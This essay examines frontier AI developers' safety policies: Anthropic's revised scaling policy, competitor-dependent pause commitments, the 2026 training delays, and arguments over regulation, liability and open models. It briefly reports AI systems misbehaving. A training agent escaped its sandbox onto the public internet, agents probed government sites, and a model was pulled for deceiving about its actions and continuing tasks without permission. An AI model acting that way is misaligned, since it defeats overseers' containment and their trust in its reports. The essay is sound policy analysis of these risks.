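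The argument also assumes that a careful company at the front makes other companies more careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and legislators later built on them, which is some evidence for his view. But nobody has shown that this influence lowered risk by more than Anthropic's own progress raised it.

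Another of Karnofsky's reasons for the rewrite was that he had felt pressure to find that no model had reached a burdensome threshold. A company should be more willing to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so is less burdensome.

One later event fits this prediction. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI research. It based this on the progress it expected rather than on what its current models had done. The company would have found this much harder to volunteer if it then had to stop work until it could keep out state-backed thieves. Still, a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and it is easy to declare a threshold met when doing so has few consequences.

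### When going ahead lowers total risk

Suppose that a careful developer's next model would add 2 in 10,000 to the chance of a catastrophe over the next year. (All the figures here are invented.) If the developer stops, its rivals' models carry a risk of 20 in 10,000. If the developer goes ahead, it takes customers from its rivals and they copy some of its safeguards, so their risk falls to 17 in 10,000 and the total is 19. Going ahead therefore lowers total risk by 1 in 10,000, even though the developer's own model would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model.

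Going ahead helps only if it reduces the rivals' risk by more than the developer adds. If the rivals copy less and their risk falls only to 19, the total rises to 21. If the new model makes them hurry and their risk climbs to 22, the total is 24. The developer can test its own model, but it has to guess what other companies would otherwise have done, and it earns money if the answer is favourable.

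Even developers that guess correctly can together produce a bad outcome. Suppose that two equally careful companies, Alpha and Beta, are each deciding whether to train a stronger generation of models. If both pause, only the risk from existing models remains. If one goes ahead alone, it cannot learn from a rival's safety research, so the risk is slightly higher than if both go ahead.

| Total risk per 10,000 (invented) | Beta pauses | Beta goes ahead |
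|---|---|---|
| Alpha pauses | 2 | 20 |
| Alpha goes ahead | 20 | 18 |

If Beta is going ahead, Alpha lowers the total risk from 20 to 18 by going ahead too. The same is true for Beta if Alpha is going ahead. So both go ahead, and the total risk is 18 when it could have been 2. Neither company can fix this by stopping alone, because that would raise the total to 20.

With these numbers, "they will do it anyway" justifies Alpha in going ahead only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that Beta will. Let q be the probability that Beta goes ahead, and assume that Alpha's choice doesn't affect it. If Alpha goes ahead, the expected risk is 18q + 20(1 − q), which equals 20 − 2q. If Alpha pauses, it is 20q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 + 18q. Going ahead has the lower expected risk only when q is above 0.9.

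The cutoff would change with other numbers, but the argument always depends on evidence about rivals and on Alpha having no influence over Beta. If Beta would match a pause, Alpha should pause, and each company then has good reason to make believable promises to the other.

A rule that binds both companies would get them to 2 without either having to trust the other. Anthropic accepts this, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. That is close to affirmative safety applied to the whole industry. The disagreement is mostly about what a company owes the public before such an arrangement exists.

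### What happened to the promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. When it published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it described this requirement as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

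The promise always had exceptions. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. The exception in version 2.0 was much broader. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk from its models would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

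When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic's policy had therefore permitted arguments from marginal risk for sixteen months. In announcing the change, Anthropic described the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, a description that omits this exception.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic had to stop if its safeguards were not ready, unless it invoked an exception. Under Version 3.0, it may continue if it explains why the benefits justify the risks, and it has to delay only if certain things are true of its competitors. In April 2026, it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and the current wording is that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from this statement, but they could not use it to show that the company had broken its policy.

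### What Anthropic now promises

The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should have to do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
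| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and warn policymakers about specific threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that can resist most attacks by leading states |
| AI systems in high-stakes settings that could commit sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
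| Automated or dramatically faster AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and better red-teaming | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic's plans differ most from its recommendations where the models are most dangerous. It expects to meet its recommendations for basic weapons help and for sabotage, though it guarantees neither. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but will not guarantee that the result is safe.

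Earlier versions of the policy tied future capabilities to ASLs with lists of required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" that particular people or systems will not cause a catastrophe. This is more sensible than committing in advance to a control that may be obsolete by the time the model arrives. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Without an outside judge, the company's own leaders decide whether its argument is strong enough.

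Every three to six months, those leaders must approve a Risk Report covering the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally. The report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

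When Anthropic argues from marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors, show how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to get governments to act. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally give final approval. If marginal risk plays a major part, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

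This procedure makes it harder to use marginal risk as a quick excuse. But it sets no limit on the absolute risk that the board and trust may approve, and the only approvals that count come from within Anthropic's own governance.

Outsiders can criticise a Risk Report but cannot block the model. Anthropic must get an external review if the report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed information a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review, and it must approve the reviewer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but disputed part of the company's reasoning about the threshold. A reviewer can disagree in public, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

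The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to replace the pressure that hard deadlines used to create. Anthropic sets public goals for improving its safeguards and reports whether it has met them. It can change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them.

The Roadmap has had at least one success. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its weapons filters as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of January 2027 and was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This suggests that a company can make good progress without threatening to stop its own work, though a goal that conflicts with a product launch will be a harder test.

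### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The obligation ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, so if it is three months ahead, the promise may delay it by about three months.

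The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction in risk.

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better one that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

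None of these promises covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic must explain itself in a Risk Report and get the necessary approvals, but it does not have to stop.

The policy's wording now also favours going ahead when the evidence is inconclusive. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to add protection if it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The promise to delay when it is in the lead requires clear evidence about what competitors are about to do, which they try to keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgement.

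Other developers have similar clauses. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition prevents the company from matching the least careful developer, but several developers could still weaken their safeguards in turn, each keeping them only slightly stronger than those of the rival it is responding to.

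Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into the threshold in its 2025 framework, under which a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that gave attackers the same help as one already on the market would not qualify, however much harm the two might do together.

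Anthropic's current policy has the most detailed procedure of the four for using marginal risk, but OpenAI's clause puts a clearer condition on the safeguards. In every case, the company that benefits from the exception decides whether it applies.

### The complaint about broken promises

Besides objecting to the content of version 3, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy, but argues that the change makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate with one another.

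In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky replies that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. He was not at Anthropic when it made them. The company can add that it always said it would revise the policy, and that a rule that increases total risk is bad even when adopted sincerely.

That may be a good reason to break a promise, but it doesn't address the objections of people who relied on it. An early commitment is useful because it still holds when it becomes hard to keep. METR and Anthropic had also anticipated competition and written exceptions for it. If the exceptions were too narrow, Anthropic could have widened them and kept stopping as the default.

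The loss of trust also weakens the argument for version 3. In the example of Alpha and Beta, each company should pause if it is confident enough that the other will. Anthropic's new commitments likewise depend on its competitors' safety measures, and it hopes that competitors will show openly what they are doing. Every abandoned promise makes the next one less believable, which gives each company more reason to expect that the others will go ahead.

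Anthropic had faced a similar complaint in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 after dropping its promise to define the next level's evaluations first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The main version history did not mention the removal, which appeared only in a linked document that marked the changes. Anthropic was much more open about its reasons in 2026.

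In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz describes version 3 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who argues that the experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead. This is a fair test, because a company in the lead cannot say that a less careful rival is forcing it to move faster. As written, the first competitor commitment largely answers his criticism, but only for models above the highest threshold and only when there is clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead.

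The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 among several reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei responded with examples of costly choices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very aggressively. These examples are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety when its leaders think it should. But Calvin objected that it had dropped its commitment to stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk, and individual good decisions do not replace that commitment.

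### The delays of autumn 2026

Within months of version 3, developers were slowing down without any agreement that rivals would do the same. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* links OpenAI's training pause in August both to the breach at Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical capability threshold.

Pressure also came from inside the companies. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI developers signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped in September that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with several other laboratories, but that some might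 refuse.

Altman then took a position that differed from the reasoning behind version 3. On 14 September, he wrote that competitive pressure on American companies should never justify recklessness, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports. He thought the companies needed governments most for international coordination but should first do what they could on their own. He added that slowing down did not mean stopping.

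OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case had assumed this could not happen. According to the report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It decided not to resume training the model involved at all.

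OpenAI paused training of its latest models because an assumption about containment had failed, and it did not cite a capability threshold. The pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

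OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, according to reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was then ahead, should hold back its strongest new models in response until about the end of the year. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

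Amodei had also called for a slowdown in September. He wanted independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to control the pace jointly, and coordination with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but thought developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also outlined legislation that would require the whole industry to do so.

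Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it required before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

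Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met its standards for more capable systems. Smaller research projects continued. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances its capabilities to help build a stronger one, so that researchers can examine the model first. Amodei proposed that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying alone.

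Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, the delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV, though other news may have contributed.

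These delays count against the strongest form of the argument for version 3, because they show that leading developers can stop some of their most important work for weeks, even with no assurance that rivals will join them. They are weaker evidence about the pause that worried Anthropic in February, which might have lasted two years while the company tried to secure its systems against the most capable states. A company that is a few months ahead can pause for weeks without falling behind, but not for two years.

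OpenAI and Anthropic also chose when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. Their decisions may persuade rivals that others would match a pause, but they do not oblige anyone to do so. Rivals that want to slow down together may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Mowshowitz argues that this problem disappears if they are responding to a law or a lawsuit.

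Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could help them agree on what counts as a strong argument for safety, but because it is voluntary, it cannot bind developers that don't join. Governments could bind those developers. In September, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon records that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

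## The view that those who would restrict AI must make the case

Trump's reluctance to slow AI development fits a view about technology much older than his administration. That view puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, so developers may go ahead if the evidence is inconclusive.

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has spent more than three decades arguing for this approach, which he calls "permissionless innovation". In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the alternative, in which inventors need approval first, the "mother, may I" approach. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his rule as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Requiring the threat to be concrete and near-term adds a demanding standard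 of proof to the burden of proof. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster in ten years' time would probably not meet that standard, however severe the disaster.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from democratic principles instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build an AI model limits freedom, while paying for better defences does not. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they ask for a stronger justification when a restriction targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens toolmakers rather than the people who misuse the tools, or is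 imposed through emergency powers.

This principle is probably the best foundation for the view, because it does not depend on AI being safe. But the people whom a model endangers have freedoms too. A company that releases a risky model also acts on a controversial belief, that the risk is small, and reasonable people who have to live with the result may reject that belief. The principle requires a government to justify itself to both groups, but it offers no way to decide between them if neither can persuade the other.

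### Doubting the risk and doubting the remedy

People who hold this view disagree about where the case for restriction fails. Some doubt the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, doubt the specific risk that AI systems will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They call this risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

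Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to reject dangerous systems in the ordinary course of their work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A model might instead behave well until it had enough power to do harm, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

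The asteroid comparison also helps their opponents. An asteroid does not become more dangerous while astronomers measure it, but developers keep building stronger models while researchers study the risk. The burden of proof matters most during the years when nobody knows whether the risk is zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that biological weapons and cyberattacks are real dangers, but they do not think governments can keep dangerous AI scarce for long. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In May 2026, they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and might eventually have to control what researchers publish.

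Still others accept that something should be done but prefer a different remedy. The Trump administration has chosen self-policing. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September 2026 six companies signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Some lawyers and economists would make developers pay for any harm they cause.

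All these doubts came up in the debate over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but that many scholars opposed the bill because the arguments for it persuaded only people who already shared its assumptions.

### Delay has victims too

The people harmed by a product that a regulator approved can be identified, but nobody knows who would have benefited from a good product that it delayed. The best-known attempt to count the losses from such delays concerns the 1962 law that made American companies prove that new drugs worked.

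Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he predicted each year's number of new compounds from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors, and the stock of drugs already developed. His equation explained about 80 per cent of the variation in those years. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new compounds a year, but companies introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

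Peltzman then used sales and prices to estimate how much patients lost by not having the missing drugs, and set this against the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He reasoned that if many drugs from before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have abandoned them as they gained experience. But those drugs had the same average market share four years after introduction as after one. He therefore concluded that the savings were very small, and put the net loss at roughly $330 million to $400 million a year, comparable to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

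Peltzman checked this against expert judgement. He read the American Medical Association's evaluations in a deliberately harsh way and counted 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or a poor choice compared with an alternative. For 1964–70, the count was 9 of 94. This suggests the law may have improved quality somewhat. But even his exaggerated estimate of the money wasted on poor drugs was much smaller than the value of the drugs that never appeared.

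In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that other changes could explain part of the gap. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries, safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive, and the thalidomide disaster had made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. They used Britain as a comparison because its drug companies faced the same changes but did not have to prove efficacy until 1971.

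Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues attributed the entire British decline to causes other than regulation, which probably made the American law look less costly than it was. They still found that the law had raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. Peltzman was therefore right about the direction of the effect but probably overstated its size. The comparison has weaknesses, since it included only two years of British data from before 1962, and Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963.

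More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". It also found that easier entry for generic drug makers lowered prices, and that this benefit outweighed the harm from weaker incentives to develop new drugs.

These studies are good evidence that demanding more proof can keep useful products off the market, but weaker evidence about rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. Peltzman's 1973 article left out the 1962 law's effects on drug safety, and the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under older safety rules. The Cato Institute (2024), a critic of the law, quotes drug researchers who thought that even the new law would not have kept thalidomide out.

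Suppose a rule reduces AI's yearly benefits by 10 per cent, the top of Peltzman's range, and a catastrophe would do harm equal to 1,000 years of those benefits (an invented figure). The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. Someone who puts the whole yearly risk at 1 in a million should therefore reject the rule, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should accept it if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. Settling the dispute requires an estimate of the danger as well as of the benefits lost to delay.

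The harm from delay is still a good reason to keep rules narrow and decisions quick. A rule that delays only the strongest new models does less harm than the drug comparison suggests, because people can keep using earlier models, while a patient whose only effective drug is still under review may have no alternative.

### When waiting is dangerous too

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more general objection that a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. The principle tells governments to act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it, but regulating and doing nothing can both cause harm. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, such as the dangers a new technology might remove.

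A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps the software's owners repair it. If a government keeps such a model from the owners while a hostile state trains its own, attacks may become easier. Restrictions could also leave thousands of businesses dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness would expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They conclude that nobody can be sure whether limiting access would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

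Sunstein's objection works well against general calls for caution, but less well against a rule that names a harm and limits its probability. He himself defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a government can approve a model next year that it held back this year, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. When both options are uncertain, there is some value in choosing the one that can be reversed.

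Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since people may die because of the delay and a country may lose a lead that it cannot regain. But Sunstein's objection applies to permissionless innovation too. Letting developers proceed until someone proves danger favours one set of risks over another, and supporters of that rule also need to justify the choice.

### Stopping the harm downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot determine whether a request is harmful. A criminal preparing fraudulent emails might ask it to summarise people's public profiles and then write a persuasive message. Each request looks like ordinary marketing, and only the criminal's software connects them. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would also refuse them from honest customers.

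They would therefore put the main defences downstream, where an attacker tries to do damage. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training help against a fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it. In biology, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also stops attackers who have never used AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which leaves time for everyone else to adapt.

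Cybersecurity gives this view some support. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so the tools became an important part of their protection. But during a painful period of adjustment, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

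This is a strong argument for spending more on defence, but a weaker one against safeguards on models. The two can work together, because a filter that stops most amateurs leaves DNA suppliers with fewer attempts to catch. Detailed instructions for making a virus spread more easily also have far fewer innocent uses than a persuasive email, so a narrow filter can block them with little effect on other users. And developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer than fixing software, which a company can do on millions of computers overnight.

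The breach at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the model responsible had not been released. Defenders of the claim could count internal testing as deployment, and stronger security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack. But if internal testing counts, the danger begins before anyone outside the developer can use the model, when only the developer can contain it.

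Resilience also depends on many organisations working to better protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for coordinating this kind of work. They suspect this is partly why restrictions are tempting, since a president can impose them on a few companies without waiting for Congress.

In practice, they are closer to moderate supporters of capability thresholds than their principles suggest. They concede that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time, but they oppose lasting attempts to control who may have a capability. If a restriction gives defenders only a few extra months, its value depends on how much they do in that time.

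### Small developers and open models

A heavy burden of proof may also protect large companies from competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, wonder at new technology has repeatedly given way to fear and then to laws that entrench established firms and discourage experiments. If much of the cost of compliance is fixed, it falls hardest on small developers. In an invented example, a safety case that costs $20 million would take 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. Fewer developers would also mean fewer researchers with the deep access to models that some safety work requires.

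Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers reply that it need not apply to small ones. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, noted that no developer had yet trained a model with as much computing power as the bill's threshold. But this protection weakens as better methods make powerful models cheaper, because exempting a small company that can build a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of the rule. A government could instead lower small developers' compliance costs, for instance by paying for shared tests.

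Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which also complicates the argument, since one would expect large companies to support a bill that favored them. But they may have disliked the cost to themselves even if the bill would have hurt their smaller rivals more.

The objection is harder to answer for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this. To meet the burden of proof, it would have to show that the model is safe no matter who uses it or how they modify it, which is probably impossible for a model with seriously dangerous abilities.

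Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm open-source development and university research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supported the bill, agreed that it might substantially inhibit open-source work but thought the danger justified this.

Outsiders can study an open model, defenders can adapt it, and no single company can cut off access to it. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not count open releases among the policies that would help however AI develops. They think such releases would make society more resilient if AI progresses as they expect, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

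A capability threshold can exempt most open models and still apply the burden of proof to the few that are dangerous. But it will achieve less if a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model. A domestic company barred from publishing its own would then lose customers, and the ban would remove little of the risk.

### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

Many people who dislike prior approval would rather let developers go ahead, then hold them liable if someone is hurt. Weil makes the best case for liability, although he wanted it in addition to SB 1047's rules.

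He objects to a list of required precautions because a developer that has completed the list has little legal reason to do more. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so legislators cannot list all the precautions that matter. It is also very hard to prove afterwards that a developer's precautions were inadequate if nobody had thought of better ones. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for new ways to prevent it. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

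Weil answers the worry about innovation by arguing that a model should still be profitable if it does more good than harm. That is true only if the developer earns enough from the good it does. If a scientist uses a model to find a cure, the developer may earn no more than a subscription fee. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit could abandon a model that society would want.

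The more serious problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. To use invented figures, suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a $200 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

| Who pays for the catastrophe | Most they can pay | Expected saving from the safeguard | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $900 million | Yes |
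| The company alone | $50 billion | $45 million | No |
| The company with $250 billion of insurance | $300 billion | $270 million | Yes |
| The company with $100 billion of insurance | $150 billion | $135 million | No |

The safeguard is worth more to society than it costs, but the company loses money by installing it because other people would bear $950 billion of the damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

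Weil's first fix is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more hazardous capabilities. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to charge less for a safer model. In the example, the safeguard is worthwhile with $250 billion of cover but not with $100 billion. Insurers may be unwilling to sell enough cover.

His second solution is to award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose that 100 minor accidents occur for every catastrophe, and that the safeguard prevents both in the same proportion. If a court adds $9.5 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the company faces the missing $950 billion in smaller amounts that it can afford. It would then install the safeguard even without insurance. But if no minor accident gives warning of a catastrophe, the company never pays these damages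 for it.

Both repairs still require an estimate of risk. The insurer needs a probability to set its price, and the court needs one to decide how much to add. Compulsory insurance also conflicts with permissionless innovation, since a developer that cannot persuade an insurer cannot deploy its model. It may be an improvement for a company with its own money at stake to make that decision instead of an official.

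Liability has other limits. After a pandemic, investigators might never discover whether a model had helped the person who started it, let alone which model. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causes among liability's main weaknesses, along with the danger that it discourages development. Strict liability could be especially hard on open-weight developers, who cannot control how people use their models and may have no income to pay for insurance. Someone who opposes a burden of proof because it would end open release therefore has reason to hesitate before choosing liability instead.

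### What would change a holder's mind

Which evidence should change a person's mind depends on what they doubt. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its threshold for much faster AI research is relevant, but it may not be enough to change his view, because he expects many of the limits on AI's effects to lie outside the laboratory.

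Fast adoption would be stronger evidence against this view. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of people rapidly adopting AI for consequential tasks, and they named the speed of adoption as a measure to watch. If banks, hospitals or armies handed important decisions to AI faster than regulators could respond, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their main reasons for calm. A model that hid its aims during careful testing and then did serious damage would also be evidence against treating deception as an ordinary engineering problem.

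Slow adoption so far is weaker evidence than it may seem. The reply *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author still thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing down would weaken the West's defences against its adversaries. Slow adoption is also no reason to worry less about misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

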